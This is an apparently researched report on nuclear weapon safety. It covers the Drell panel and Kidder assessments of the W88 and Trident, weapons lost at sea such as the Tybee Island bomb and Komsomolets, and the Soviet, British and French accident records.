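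Von Hippel attributed the difference between the two assessments largely to the questions Congress had asked. The Drell panel had to advise on safety, while Kidder had to say how many nuclear tests safety would require. By 1990 the weapons laboratories were using safety as their main argument against a test ban, which Kidder considered an important goal. Von Hippel found that the panel and Kidder disagreed little about which weapons had problems. They differed over more ambitious designs, such as a warhead that kept its plutonium in a hardened capsule, apart from the explosive, until arming. The panel wanted the laboratories to study such designs aggressively. Kidder expected the designs to require a very large number of tests and doubted that the gain would justify the cost.

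The panel had the stronger case on the W88, because it asked for measurements before the Navy built many more warheads, and Kidder conceded, with the phrase "to date," that the tests were incomplete. Kidder was more convincing on aircraft, where the government could remove most of the danger in a few weeks at almost no cost.

The Navy and the Pentagon made different arguments against changing the W88. Rear Admiral John Mitchell, who ran the Navy's missile programme, told a Senate committee in May 1993 that there would be "no gain in safety" from insensitive explosive, which is hard to reconcile with the figures in the table. John Deutch, a senior Pentagon official, had argued a few days earlier that the change would not be worth its cost of more than $3 billion.

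Deutch's argument holds up better. The panel put clean-up at half a billion dollars per warhead, so cleaning up after all eight warheads around a motor had gone off would cost about $4 billion. On clean-up costs alone, spending $3 billion would pay only if such an accident were at least about 75% likely over the missile's life. This calculation leaves out deaths, the loss of a submarine base, any nuclear yield and the public reaction. Von Hippel believed the panel feared that a plutonium accident could turn Americans against nuclear deterrence, as earlier accidents had turned them against nuclear power.

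### What happened to the recommendations

Retiring weapons solved most of the problems before any redesign could. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took strategic bombers off alert, withdrew nuclear artillery shells and short-range missiles for destruction, and removed tactical weapons from surface ships. He also cancelled SRAM II, the missile meant to solve the SRAM-A problem. The weapons with the worst safety records on paper were put into storage or marked for scrapping. Kidder had called for nearly all of these steps two months earlier.

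Only three warhead types without insensitive explosive were due to stay in service: the W76 and W88 on submarine missiles and the W78 on the Minuteman III. All three already had modern electrical safety. Kidder estimated that 11 to 13 nuclear tests would be enough to give all three missiles warheads with insensitive explosive and fire-resistant pits. If only the W88 were replaced, the W89, designed for the cancelled missile, could take its place after three or four tests. The United States stopped testing in 1992, and these tests never took place.

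The Pentagon had already decided against the change. Its senior nuclear official told the Senate in March 1992 that there was not enough evidence to justify replacing the warheads or the propellant of any ballistic missile. The Air Force also rejected fire-resistant pits for bombs that already had insensitive explosive, because it judged that the installation work would add more risk than the pits would remove.

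The Navy did change how it loaded the missiles. Crews had been lowering each missile into the submarine with its warheads already attached. Now they attached the warheads once the missile was in its tube, so a dropped missile could no longer set off a ring of warheads on the dock. Drell said there was now "no worry" about that accident. The change removed the scenario that had most concerned his panel, and it required no new warhead, nuclear test or reduction in range.

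Drell and Peurifoy later wrote an article arguing that nobody should alter the nuclear components of a warhead that could not be tested afterwards. They suggested other changes if the Trident still seemed too risky: putting a blast shield around the motor, changing the propellant, or removing the third stage and carrying four warheads instead of eight over the same range. Mello cites the article as evidence that the safety question was closed. The article at least shows that Peurifoy, who had spent years pressing for safer weapons, thought an untested redesign could be worse than a known flaw.

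In 2026 the same three warheads still use conventional explosive, and by independent estimates they make up more than half of the American stockpile. The United States has since refurbished the W76 and replaced the W88's ageing explosive with new conventional explosive. The W87-1, the planned successor to the W78, is designed to use insensitive explosive.

The Navy's next warhead, the W93, is due in the mid-2030s. The government has promised that it will be safer and intends to base its nuclear components on designs tested before 1992. Its designers face much the same trade-off as the Navy did in 1983, between a safer but heavier explosive and missile range. The choice is easier now because Trident missiles have for years carried about four or five warheads on average, and a heavier explosive reduces the range of a half-loaded missile much less than that of a full one. That advantage would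 disappear if the Navy filled the empty places.

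## Lost weapons that were never recovered

For much of the 1970s and 1980s, the United States kept about a quarter of its nuclear stockpile at sea. *Declassified*, a Federation of American Scientists analysis of Pentagon figures, puts the peak at 6,191 weapons in 1975. The practice ended in 1991, when President Bush withdrew tactical weapons from surface ships. Some weapons sank with ships and aircraft, and crews dropped others into the sea to save damaged aircraft.

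The table lists the publicly known losses at sea that nobody has fully recovered. The weapon counts for the Soviet submarines are mostly outside estimates.

| Country | Date | Place | What was lost | Fissile core aboard? | Water depth (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | March 1956 | Mediterranean | Two nuclear capsules, no bomb | Yes, the capsules | Unknown |
| US | July 1957 | Atlantic, off the US east coast | Two bombs | No | Unknown |
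| US | February 1958 | Wassaw Sound, Georgia | Mark 15 bomb | No, but disputed | 8–40 |
| US | September 1959 | Pacific, off Washington and Oregon | Anti-submarine weapon | No | Unknown |
| US | December 1965 | Pacific, near the Ryukyu Islands | B43 bomb | Yes | 16,200 |
| US | May 1968 | Atlantic, south-west of the Azores | USS Scorpion, probably two nuclear torpedoes | Yes | About 9,800 |
| USSR | March 1968 | Pacific, north-west of Hawaii | K-129, three missiles and some nuclear torpedoes | Yes | About 16,500 |
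| USSR | April 1970 | Bay of Biscay | K-8, probably several nuclear torpedoes | Yes | About 15,000 |
| USSR | October 1986 | Atlantic, east of Bermuda | K-219, probably 30 or more warheads | Yes | About 18,000 |
| USSR | April 1989 | Norwegian Sea | K-278 Komsomolets, two nuclear torpedoes | Yes | 5,510 |

### Why the counts differ

The usual figure for lost American weapons is six, which appears in both Atomic Archive's *Broken Arrows* and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023). There are two ways to get six from the Department of Defense list. One is to count the entries that describe something nuclear vanishing at sea, assuming the classified entry for spring 1968 is the Scorpion. The other is to count the five missing weapons the list describes and add one for the classified entry. Neither method is quite right, because the first includes a 1956 aircraft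 that carried no weapon and both count the Scorpion once, though it probably carried two weapons.

Other totals depend on what counts as lost. In 1950 crews jettisoned one bomb off British Columbia and another over the St Lawrence River in Quebec. The conventional explosive in both detonated, leaving no bomb to find, and the second scattered nearly 100 pounds of uranium. The uranium part still buried at Goldsboro and the piece that may lie under the ice at Thule are only components. The Navy recovered the fourth Palomares bomb after 80 days. CBS News' *Long-Missing H-Bomb A Risk?* counts 11 lost bombs, perhaps including some of these. FAS writes of "dozens", which makes sense only if it includes the Soviet submarines.

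Published locations of lost weapons can be wrong. Atomic Archive places the 1959 loss in Puget Sound, an inland waterway near Seattle, but the Department of Defense corrected its own entry in January 1982 to put the crash about 100 miles out in the Pacific.

### Tybee Island, 1958

Early on 5 February 1958, Major Howard Richardson was flying a B-47 home to Florida after a practice raid on Reston, Virginia, which stood in for a Soviet city. The plane carried a Mark 15 hydrogen bomb because the Air Force routinely let crews train with real bombs that had no nuclear capsule. An F-86 fighter descended into the bomber, breaking the main beam of one wing and leaving an engine hanging from it. The fighter's pilot ejected safely.

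Richardson headed for Hunter Air Force Base at Savannah, Georgia, where the runway was under construction and its near end was rough. He told CBS News he feared that if he landed short, the plane would catch on the edge of the runway and the bomb would shoot forward through the plane. After three failed attempts to land, he got permission to drop the bomb. He released it from about 7,200 feet over Wassaw Sound, near Tybee Island. The crew saw no explosion, and Richardson landed safely.

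About 100 Navy personnel with hand-held sonar and cable sweeps searched three square miles of shallow water for more than nine weeks. On 16 April the Air Force declared the bomb irretrievably lost. Later that year the Atomic Energy Commission banned real nuclear bombs from training flights.

The dispute over the capsule began four decades later, when Derek Duke, a retired Air Force pilot, found a 1966 letter containing testimony to Congress by Jack Howard. Howard was the Sandia engineer who had demonstrated coded locks to the military, and by 1966 he was a senior Pentagon official. According to In These Times, he described the Tybee bomb as a "complete weapon, a bomb with a nuclear capsule", and said it was one of two such losses. CBS News reports four complete weapons. The difference would make sense if Howard meant that four weapons were missing and two of them were complete.

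The bomb would have been much more dangerous with a capsule inserted. Nukestrat's *Nuclear Bomb Dropped in Georgia*, a commentary on declassified Air Force documents, cites an official estimate for a bomb of this type with its capsule in place. If the explosive detonated at one point, there was a 15% chance of a nuclear yield of up to 40,000 pounds of TNT equivalent, 10,000 times the four-pound limit for a one-point-safe weapon.

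The evidence that there was no capsule is much stronger. The day before the accident, Richardson signed a custody receipt with "simulated" handwritten on it. The receipt also barred the Air Force from inserting an active capsule at any time. Richardson has always said there was none. Howard made his statement eight years after the accident and later withdrew it.

The receipt would mean little if the bomb had been a Mark 15 Mod 2, a later version with a sealed pit. The Air Force Nuclear Weapons and Counterproliferation Agency's *Air Force Search & Recovery Assessment* (2001) uses production records to rule this out. Kits for converting bombs to the Mod 2 were not ready until December 1957, and conversions began in March 1958, but technicians' only opportunity to convert this bomb was during maintenance in July 1956.

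Doubters also cite Howard Dixon, a former Air Force sergeant who loaded nuclear weapons. He could not remember a single bomb in 31 years that was not fully armed when it was loaded onto an aircraft. His memory can't be a reliable guide to 1958, because the bomb that fell near Florence, South Carolina, five weeks after the Tybee accident had no capsule either.

Richardson's decision would have been far more dangerous with a sealed-pit bomb. Three weeks before the collision, an Air Force memo estimated a one in 500 chance of a nuclear detonation if a crew jettisoned such a bomb with its safety pins out, compared with one in 10,000 in a crash. One in 500 is 2,000 times the accident limit that Carl Walske set a decade later. Yet Eisenhower's reassuring briefing on accidental detonation came seven months after the memo.

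### The decision to leave the bomb in place

In August 2000 Duke gave the Howard letter to his congressman, who asked the Air Force to look again. Engineers from Sandia and Los Alamos calculated how the bomb would have fallen and concluded that it was probably intact, nose down, with its tail 5 to 15 feet below the seabed. Nobody has located the bomb, although the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation writes that a survey "revealed" it at this depth.

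A new search would be difficult because side-scan sonar does not show objects under mud, and a magnetometer is of little use when the bomb contains hardly any iron. A sub-bottom profiler, which sends low-frequency sound into the seabed, could work, but it covers only a narrow strip at a time. The Navy estimated that searching would take twelve days per square mile, over an area of one to 20 square miles. Divers would then have to uncover every suspicious object. The search alone would cost between $1.7 million and $7.5 million, with a very low chance of success.

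Recovering the bomb could also do more harm than leaving it. The bomb contains about 400 pounds of conventional explosive, which may have become less sensitive in salt water but could still detonate if moved. The aquifer that supplies most of coastal Georgia's fresh water lies below the sound, under 40 to 50 feet of clay. Digging through the clay could let in seawater, which would flow towards Savannah. An undisturbed bomb seemed to pose little danger, since hurricanes usually shift only the top two or three feet of the seabed.

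The Air Force decided to leave it. The assessment acknowledged that this would mean "continuing doubt", but also raised the question of whether officials could stop a search once they had started one.

Duke kept looking, towing Geiger counters behind a boat, and in 2004 he reported high radiation near Wassaw Island. That September, a government team took more than 20,000 readings and 12 seabed samples there. *Air Force releases findings of Wassaw Sound survey* (Gettle, 2005) reports that the team traced the radiation to natural minerals and found no man-made enriched uranium. The survey refuted Duke's claim to have found the bomb, but it gives little information about where the bomb is, because five feet of mud would block almost all the radiation from its uranium.

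### Other American losses

The B-47 that disappeared in March 1956 was flying from Florida to an overseas base. It descended through cloud to meet a tanker over the Mediterranean and never made contact. The Broken Arrow Project's *March 10, 1956* places the presumed crash site on the Algerian coast, near the Moroccan border or just west of Oran. French troops and Spanish and British ships found no trace of the aircraft, its crew or the two capsules of fissile material. Keeping the capsules separate from the bombs had a drawback in this case, because a capsule in its carrying case is harder to find than a bomb and more useful to a thief.

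In July 1957 a C-124 transport lost power in two engines after leaving Delaware. The crew pushed out two of its three bombs to stay in the air, then landed near Atlantic City with the third bomb and the only nuclear capsule on board. A search found neither of the jettisoned bombs.

In 1965, an A-4 attack aircraft carrying a complete B43 hydrogen bomb rolled off an elevator of the carrier USS Ticonderoga and sank with its pilot. In 1981 the Defense Department reported that the accident happened more than 500 miles from land. Navy documents cited by FAS put the ship about 80 miles from Japan's Ryukyu Islands, on its way from Vietnam to the Japanese port of Yokosuka. Japan did not allow nuclear weapons on its territory, so the true position was embarrassing for both governments.

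The submarine USS Scorpion sank in May 1968 with all 99 men aboard. The Navy found and photographed the wreck and has reported no significant release of radioactive material there.

The Navy came close to losing more weapons in November 1975, when the carrier USS John F. Kennedy collided with the cruiser USS Belknap near Sicily. The collision started a fire, and the admiral in charge sent a Broken Arrow alert warning that nuclear warheads were probably in it. The fire stopped a few metres from the Belknap's nuclear magazine. The Defense Department's list of 32 accidents does not include this one.

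### Four Soviet submarines

K-129, a diesel-powered missile submarine, sank in the Pacific in March 1968 for reasons that remain disputed. K-8, a nuclear-powered attack submarine, caught fire in the Bay of Biscay in April 1970. It surfaced but sank in heavy seas four days later with 52 men aboard.

The Soviet submarine K-219 probably accounts for more unrecovered warheads than all the other losses combined. FAS estimates that another submarine of the same class carried 16 missiles with 32 warheads. In October 1986 seawater leaked into one of K-219's missile tubes and the propellant exploded. The missile used nitrogen tetroxide, the same oxidiser as the Titan II. The submarine surfaced but sank three days later while a Soviet ship was trying to tow it home.

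Komsomolets caught fire at a depth of 335 metres on 7 April 1989 and surfaced before it sank. Of the 69 crew, 42 died.

### What can still happen to a warhead on the seabed

A nuclear explosion is very unlikely because a weapon lying in seawater has no working power supply for its detonators. Its batteries are typically inert, and salt water ruins wiring and capacitors. An impact or a careless recovery could still set off the conventional explosive at one point. That should give no significant nuclear yield if the weapon is one-point safe, but outsiders can't check whether the Soviet designs are. Water can also help a chain reaction by slowing neutrons, so engineers consider whether a flooded core could become critical. That would probably produce heat and radiation, not an explosion, because the reaction would drive the water and fissile material apart. The 2001 assessment of the Tybee bomb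 found no practical risk of this.

The casing of a lost warhead will eventually corrode through. Seawater will then turn the plutonium metal into an oxide that barely dissolves and tends to stick to sediment, so most of it should stay near the wreck. The caesium-137 and strontium-90 in reactor fuel dissolve easily and drift away, but they decay much faster than plutonium-239. After 300 years, about a thousandth of the caesium will remain, compared with 99% of the plutonium-239. Measurements can show that a warhead is not leaking now, but they cannot guarantee that its casing will last as long as its plutonium.

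### Measurements at Komsomolets

Scientists have studied Komsomolets more closely than any other wreck carrying nuclear weapons. Early investigations found its hull cracked and seawater in contact with the torpedoes, and Russia sealed the torpedo compartment in the mid-1990s. Norway has monitored the site every year since 1990, but it was hard to tell from the surface how close to the wreck each sample was taken. In 2019 a Norwegian team used a remotely operated vehicle, Ægir 6000, to take samples right beside the hull.

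The team published its full analysis in March 2026. *Sunken nuclear submarine is leaking radioactive material intermittently* (Johnston, 2026) reports that the reactor is leaking in bursts through a ventilation pipe. The water there contained up to about 800 becquerels of caesium-137 per litre, some 800,000 times the normal level in the Norwegian Sea and 80 times the World Health Organization's guidance level for drinking water. The sea dilutes the releases quickly, and the team found little build-up nearby.

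The samples from the pipe also contained plutonium. *Status of the sunken nuclear submarine Komsomolets* (2024), a summary by Norway's nuclear safety authority (DSA), explains that the isotope ratios indicated damaged reactor fuel in direct contact with seawater, rather than a leak from the warheads. Weapons plutonium is almost all plutonium-239, while reactor plutonium usually contains more of the heavier isotopes. Near the torpedo compartment, the team found no plutonium from the warheads, and the Russian seals were still in place.

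A Russian study of seabed sediment, published in 2026, reached the same conclusion. Plutonium near the wreck was at the normal Arctic level, according to The Barents Observer's *37 years on, no signs of leakage from plutonium warheads*. The highest level among the study's 22 sites was north of Novaya Zemlya and came from nuclear test fallout.

Johnston also mentions a 1994 Russian expedition that found plutonium leaking from one warhead. The recent studies do not support a continuing leak, but they can't rule out a small one before the compartment was sealed. The Norwegian samples date from 2019, so they are not direct evidence of how well the seals are holding now.

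### Who knows where the weapon is

In the summer of 1974, the CIA raised part of the sunken Soviet submarine K-129 from a depth of about three miles. The Soviet Navy had searched for the submarine and failed to find it, but the US Navy worked out its position from underwater sound recordings and photographed the wreck. The CIA then had a special ship built, the Hughes Glomar Explorer, and spread the story that the billionaire Howard Hughes planned to mine the ocean floor. The ship lowered a giant claw and gripped a section of the hull, but most of that section broke off on the way up. The CIA recovered the bodies of six sailors and, according to unconfirmed reports, two nuclear torpedoes.

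The Soviet Union had lost control of those weapons six years earlier, when its main adversary knew where they were and it no longer did. A coded lock would not have helped, because it can stop someone from using a weapon but not from studying it. Moscow handled Komsomolets very differently. Montgomery's *The Komsomolets Disaster*, an article published by the CIA, describes Russian requests for foreign scientific help as unprecedented. Help with sampling and sealing meant letting other countries near the wreck, but it also made a secret recovery much harder.

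The Tybee bomb is within reach of a private diver, and after the attacks of September 2001 some people in Savannah worried that terrorists might look for it. The 2001 assessment included a budget for guarding the site, but only if a search found the bomb. Until then, the bomb is protected mainly because its location is unknown.

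## The Soviet, British and French accident records

American nuclear accidents are the best known partly because the US government has admitted to so many. The Defense Department published a list of them in 1981, and researchers have since obtained many of the files behind it. The Soviet Union never published a comparable list. Britain published one in 2003, after a newspaper had spent six years pressing for it, and France has no public list.

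A count by country would therefore measure openness as much as safety, so it is more useful to judge the evidence for each accident. An accident counts as confirmed here if the government has acknowledged it or official documents describe it. It is probable if named participants or well-informed histories describe it, but outsiders can't check the documents. It is uncertain if the only evidence is circumstantial or comes from a single unsupported account.

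### The Soviet Union and Russia

Podvig (2025) writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that documents about Soviet accidents are "virtually nonexistent". He relies mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. He is fairly confident that the most serious accidents have come to light, but nobody outside the Russian system can test that.

The Soviet Union seems to have had far fewer accidents with bombs than the United States because it did not fly them around. In the first decade, the nuclear industry stored the weapons as components and assembled them itself. In 1958 a separate branch of the Defence Ministry, the 12th Main Directorate, took over, and it still has custody of Russia's stored warheads. Bombers and early ballistic missiles were kept unarmed, and the directorate's units would have taken the warheads out of storage and fitted them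 only if ordered.

Soviet planners could accept this delay because they expected a long crisis before any nuclear war. They gave up some of the readiness that "always" required, but kept the kind of protection the Americans had lost when they stopped using the removable capsule.

The two main exceptions were naval crews, who took custody of warheads when they went to sea, and missiles in silos, which carried warheads all the time from the late 1960s. Nearly all the known accidents come from these two groups, which supports Podvig's explanation. But the pattern may also reflect secrecy, since a submarine fire is much harder to hide than a warhead dropped inside a closed depot.

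| Accident | Main evidence | Grade | Nuclear weapons involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber lands with a live bomb after an aborted test, 1955 | Accounts of the test programme | Probable | Yes |
| Two UR-100 missiles explode in their silos, 1967 | Later official account | Confirmed, with few details | Yes |
| Missile explodes during loading at Vilyuchinsk, 1977 | Russian newspaper article of 2008 | Probable | Yes, one warhead |
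| Explosions at the Severomorsk naval depot, 1984 | Western press and intelligence reports | Probable | No evidence of any |
| Fire on the submarine Ekaterinburg in dry dock, 2011 | Public event | Confirmed | Uncertain, perhaps 64 warheads |

The accident at Vilyuchinsk, in Kamchatka, closely resembled the one at Damascus three years later. A crew was loading a nuclear-armed R-29 missile into a submarine when someone damaged its fuel tanks by mistake. The missile caught fire and exploded, and the warhead landed in the water, where a team recovered it undamaged. The R-29 used liquid propellants much like the Titan II's, so the U.S. Air Force could have learned something from the accident if Moscow had made it public.

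After the two silo explosions of 1967, the Strategic Rocket Forces adopted procedures that kept warheads away from the riskiest work. Crews installed a warhead only after the missile was in its silo and fueled. In the 1970s, when some UR-100s were kept in their silos to test how long they would last, crews removed the warheads. According to an official account, no armed missile has exploded in a silo since. This is plausible, but the service that made the claim also controls the evidence.

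The Severomorsk explosions destroyed a large stock of the Northern Fleet's missiles and reportedly killed at least 200 people. The missiles described in Western reports were conventional, though the explosions often appear in lists of nuclear accidents. Podvig knows of no accident involving non-strategic nuclear weapons. He also finds it striking that thousands of these weapons were withdrawn to Russia as the Soviet Union collapsed, mostly by rail and apparently without incident, though he accepts that some incidents may have gone unreported. Strategic warheads were a separate problem, with 3,429 left in other republics according to the National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016).

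American records fill a few of the gaps. According to FAS, the submarine USS Pintado hit a Soviet missile submarine almost head-on near Petropavlovsk in May 1974. The Soviet boat probably carried 32 warheads. Even the total number of Soviet nuclear weapons lost at sea is uncertain. Podvig cites 25 weapons on three submarines, while other estimates put more than 30 on K-219 alone.

### Soviet safeguards and the habit of disbelief

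Coded blocking devices similar to American PALs reached Soviet weapons much later than American ones. Until then, commanders relied on custody and on authorisation codes that units compared with copies issued in advance. In the 1970s the Soviet Union built a new command system that, in peacetime, was physically unable to carry out a launch order until the leadership sent a "preliminary command" to connect its equipment. One designer told Podvig that the designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as likely as a catastrophic asteroid impact, though no test could confirm that it was. Public sources contain much less about the warheads themselves, including whether they had anything like strong links.

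In the mid-1970s, a fault sent an automatic order to the Strategic Rocket Forces' command centres to go on combat alert. Only one of about thirty centres obeyed, and the others recognised the order as a mistake. The account comes from Valery Yarynich, a former officer in the force, so the incident is probable. The centres' response was reassuring for "never", but much less so for "always", because crews who expect false orders may hesitate over a real one.

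The same distrust helped in September 1983, when satellites indicated that several missiles were coming from the United States and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. Many accounts credit him with preventing a nuclear war. Podvig thinks this exaggerates the danger, since the leadership would probably have done no more than send the preliminary command and wait for explosions on Soviet territory. He finds no evidence that the General Staff considered acting on the alarm.

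### Trying to declassify the submarine accidents

In July 2002 the environmental group Bellona asked Russia's defence minister to release information about accidents on 15 named nuclear submarines. These were mainly reactor accidents, but several of the submarines were built to carry nuclear missiles. According to *Bellona Demands Declassification of Accidents Aboard Soviet Submarines* (Alimov, 2003), the navy's commander-in-chief replied that November and acknowledged only one accident, the 1961 reactor failure on K-19, which a Hollywood film had just made famous. He wrote that the navy knew of no open sources describing the others.

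Bellona went to court, arguing that Russian law forbids classifying emergencies that threaten public health. A district court refused to hear the case because it concerned state secrets. In August 2003 the Moscow City Court agreed that the case did not belong in the lower court and was due to hear it that autumn. Alexander Nikitin, who chaired Bellona's St Petersburg office, had already spent 11 months in custody over an earlier report before the Supreme Court acquitted him in 2000.

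The navy's denial is hard to believe, but Bellona's list has mistakes. It dates an accident on the submarine K-387 to 1967, four years before work on the vessel began. Without the navy's files, nobody can tell whether Bellona got the date or the submarine wrong, or whether the accident happened at all.

### Britain's published list

In 1966 a minister told Parliament that there had been "no accidents or mishaps involving British nuclear weapons", according to *Nuclear Weapons Accidents*, an extract from Hansard, the official record of debates. The Ministry of Defence's own list later showed that this was untrue. In 1960 a Royal Air Force lorry in a nuclear convoy had lost its brakes on a hill in Lincolnshire and overturned, and two more transport incidents followed in 1963.

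In 1992 the ministry admitted to "some twenty" accidents and incidents since 1960, and in 2001 it told Parliament about seven accidents. When it refused to give *The Guardian* details, the newspaper complained to the Parliamentary Ombudsman. She ruled that the details could not harm national security because many of the weapons no longer existed. *Playing With Fire* (Burt 2017), a study for the campaign group Nuclear Information Service, credits this complaint with forcing the ministry to release the fuller list in October 2003.

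Nukewatch's *UK Nuclear Weapon Safety* (2003) reproduces the list. It has 19 numbered entries, seven classed as "accidents" and the rest as "incidents", with notes on a few other events. All are confirmed, and according to the ministry none released radioactive material. In January 1987, for example, a lorry carrying two WE177 bombs skidded on ice in Wiltshire and rolled onto its side.

The ministry's categories are hard to follow. It lists a Land Rover reversing into a warhead carrier in 1973 as an accident, although the warheads were undamaged, but lists a WE177 that fell about a metre off a trolley in Germany in 1984, damaging its casing, as only an incident. The American researchers had left out a Navy warhead that fell eight feet and was dented, so they would probably have excluded all seven British accidents from their list. The British total of seven is therefore not comparable with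 the American total of 32.

The descriptions are also very brief. The entry for September 1988 mentions a road accident involving an unloaded convoy. Burt adds that a sports car hit one of the warhead carriers head-on, spilling petrol around both vehicles, and that the car's driver died.

For ten of the 19 entries, the ministry stated that no specific record of any enquiry or follow-up remained. One was a breakdown on the M25 motorway in December 1991, 12 years before the ministry's statement. Burt cites a ministry report on it dated the following day. The list's compilers may not have counted this report as an enquiry or may not have found it. According to Hansard's *Nuclear Weapons*, ministers told Parliament in the 1990s that a central database held the accident records.

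Burt's count of 110 events over 65 years includes 14 accidents in production, 21 security breaches and 45 accidents to nuclear-capable ships, submarines and aircraft, which were not always carrying nuclear weapons. The total is therefore a better guide to how often things went wrong around the weapons than to how often the weapons themselves were in danger.

Some cases rest on memoirs. Air Commodore M. J. Allisstone, who commanded nuclear convoys in the early 1960s, recalled a lorry loaded with a nuclear weapon whose engine ran out of control on a hill near Reading. The crew jumped out, the handbrake released, and the lorry rolled into the front room of a house. The elderly resident was unhurt. Allisstone wrote that he had to notify the prime minister's office. The accident is not on the 2003 list, but the account is probably true, since he was personally involved and published it under his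 own name.

### Violet Club and the Oxburgh review

The core of Violet Club, Britain's first high-yield bomb to enter service, was a hollow shell containing more highly enriched uranium than it takes to sustain a chain reaction. An accident that crushed the shell could therefore have caused a nuclear yield. To prevent this, technicians filled the hollow with thousands of small steel balls, which they had to drain out before the bomb could work.

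Crews could not remove the balls in flight, so a bomber would have taken off on a war mission without their protection. Like the removable capsule, the balls were simple, but American crews could wait until they were in the air to insert the capsule. Burt reports that the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston insisted on being consulted before anyone moved the bomb, and banned moving its assembled warhead by road. The hazard is confirmed, but this doesn't mean that an accident came close to setting off a bomb.

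By 1992 Britain's weapons were much more modern. The Drell panel's findings in the United States led the government to ask the Defence Ministry's chief scientific adviser, Sir Ronald Oxburgh, to review them. It accepted all 20 of his recommendations. According to Bellamy (1992), in *Parliament and Politics*, the review was favourable about the safety of individual weapons, but less so about the arrangements for the whole system of missiles, warheads and submarines.

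Oxburgh wanted an independent "champion" for nuclear weapon safety. The ministry created the post of Nuclear Weapon Safety Adviser, and by 2004 had replaced it with a Nuclear Weapon Regulator (Hansard, 2004). By 1996 the ministry had carried out 18 of the 20 recommendations.

Ministers pointed out that Britain already had an independent advisory committee on weapon safety, which the Drell panel wanted for the United States. It dated from 1959, and its 12 members came from outside the ministry. That was an advantage over the American committees, whose members mostly reported to the service they were judging. However, the British committee's annual budget was about £37,000, according to another parliamentary answer, which would not have paid for much independent testing. Burt also objects that the present regulator is still part of the ministry.

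In December 1992 a minister said that every British design then in the active stockpile had been declared one-point safe before it entered service (Hansard, 1992). He did not publish the tests, so outsiders still cannot check the claim. His answer did not cover retired designs such as Violet Club.

### Convoys on British roads

British warheads travel by road between the Berkshire factories that build and service them and the naval depot at Coulport in Scotland. Volunteers follow the convoys and report breakdowns to the press, so road transport is the best-documented part of the British record.

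*Nukes of Hazard* (2017), a report by the journalist Rob Edwards, counts eight convoy accidents from 1960 to 1991 that the ministry had admitted, and 180 safety incidents from 2000 to 2016 that it later disclosed under freedom of information law. The 180 incidents averaged nearly one every five weeks. Most were minor, such as breakdowns, wrong turnings, software faults and bumps between escort vehicles. Writing in *Revealed* in January, Edwards (2023) reported 40 more safety incidents.

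The ministry's emergency exercises are more worrying than the breakdowns, because they tested how people would respond to a serious crash, while the breakdowns don't even show how a warhead would behave in one. Edwards read the reviews of seven exercises, whose scenarios included multiple crashes, fires and contamination over cities, and concluded that the emergency services and the military would have serious difficulty coping.

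### American weapons in Britain

The best-known accident in Britain involved American bombs. On 27 July 1956 a B-47 practising landings at Lakenheath, in eastern England, slid off the runway and crashed into a storage building containing three Mark 6 bombs, killing all four crew members. The Broken Arrow Project's *July 27, 1956* prints the Defense Department's summary alongside an account by the Center for Defense Information, a research group. The Department confirmed that the accident damaged the weapons, but did not name the base or mention the deaths.

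Firefighters put out the burning fuel before it ignited any of the roughly 8,000 pounds of high explosive in each bomb. There were no nuclear capsules in the bombs or the building, so an explosion would have destroyed the building and scattered weakly radioactive uranium nearby. A retired American general greatly exaggerated the danger when later saying that part of eastern England might have become a desert.

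A less famous accident threatened far more weapons. In November 1970 a fire burned for four hours aboard USS Canopus, which serviced American missile submarines at Holy Loch in Scotland, and killed three men. According to FAS, two submarines with 96 warheads between them were moored alongside, and only one pulled away. The fire did not reach the warheads, which may be why the accident is not among the 32 on the Defense Department's list.

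### France: memoirs and a collision

French officials face little legal pressure to disclose accidents. France has had a law on access to administrative documents since 1978, although Pelopidas (2019), in *France*, a study of how the country controls its nuclear forces, writes that there is no French freedom of information act. The law exempts defence secrets, and since 2008 the government has also been able to keep documents about making and handling nuclear weapons secret forever. Pelopidas adds that most histories of the French programme depend on a few former officials, so several books that agree may all be repeating one person's story.

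The most serious known French accident took place in 1966 at Orange, in southern France. A short circuit made a screen display a wartime take-off order, and a pilot took off with a nuclear weapon. He ignored his base's first calls to return because they did not follow the correct procedure, and he returned only when he ran short of fuel.

The pilot did what "always" required, because an enemy could have sent a false recall. But this meant that a real recall could fail if it was worded wrongly. Some French accounts treat the episode as proof that the system was robust. Robert Galan, a former pilot in the same force, thought the landing was very dangerous because the first French bombs were so sensitive. Admiral Philippon, President de Gaulle's private chief of staff, admitted in his memoirs that he never told de Gaulle about the incident. It probably happened, and Philippon's admission strengthens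 the case because it does him no credit. *L'Illusion nucléaire* (2019), a French book critical of the deterrent, covers the flight in a section titled "Les omissions".

France has also had trouble with the "always" half of the dilemma. After President Georges Pompidou died in office in 1974, the interim president, Alain Poher, said that the medallion meant to contain the launch codes was empty. One general recalled that the bomber force received a message to ignore any order from the presidency, since nobody knew where the code was. An intelligence service locksmith reportedly had to open Pompidou's safe. Accounts conflict, so the details are uncertain.

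In a confirmed accident on the night of 3 February 2009, the French and British missile submarines Le Triomphant and HMS Vanguard, both nuclear-armed, collided underwater in the Atlantic. Three days later France announced that Le Triomphant had struck a submerged object, "probably a container", and it later admitted that the object was another submarine. In reply to a freedom of information request, Britain wrote that the two had touched at very low speed and that nuclear safety was never compromised. Neither government has published an investigation that would let outsiders check Britain's account.

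Pelopidas also lists at least 15 serious accidents to nuclear-capable Mirage 2000N jets, including eight collisions with birds or ultralight aircraft. None of the accidents directly involved a nuclear weapon.

France has a delegate for defence nuclear safety (DSND), who reports to ministers, and an inspector of nuclear armaments, who answers directly to the president. The civil nuclear safety authority does not oversee the weapons. The delegate and the inspector may know of accidents that the public does not. *How to hide a cloud*, a historical study of French atmospheric tests, distinguishes "strategic secrets", which protect the arsenal, from "dark secrets", which hid measurements of radioactivity. An old accident report may contain both kinds, and permanent classification keeps both from the public.

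### What each country has disclosed

| Country | Official accident list | Other main sources | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 32 accidents, 1950–1980 | Freedom of information releases, declassified histories | Years after 1980; some naval accidents |
| Britain | Seven accidents and 12 incidents, 1960–1991 | Freedom of information releases, convoy watchers, memoirs | Years before 1960; missing enquiry records |
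| Soviet Union and Russia | None | Memoirs, interviews, foreign observation | Almost all documents; warhead safety design |
| France | None | Memoirs, interviews with officials | Accident reports, which may stay secret permanently |

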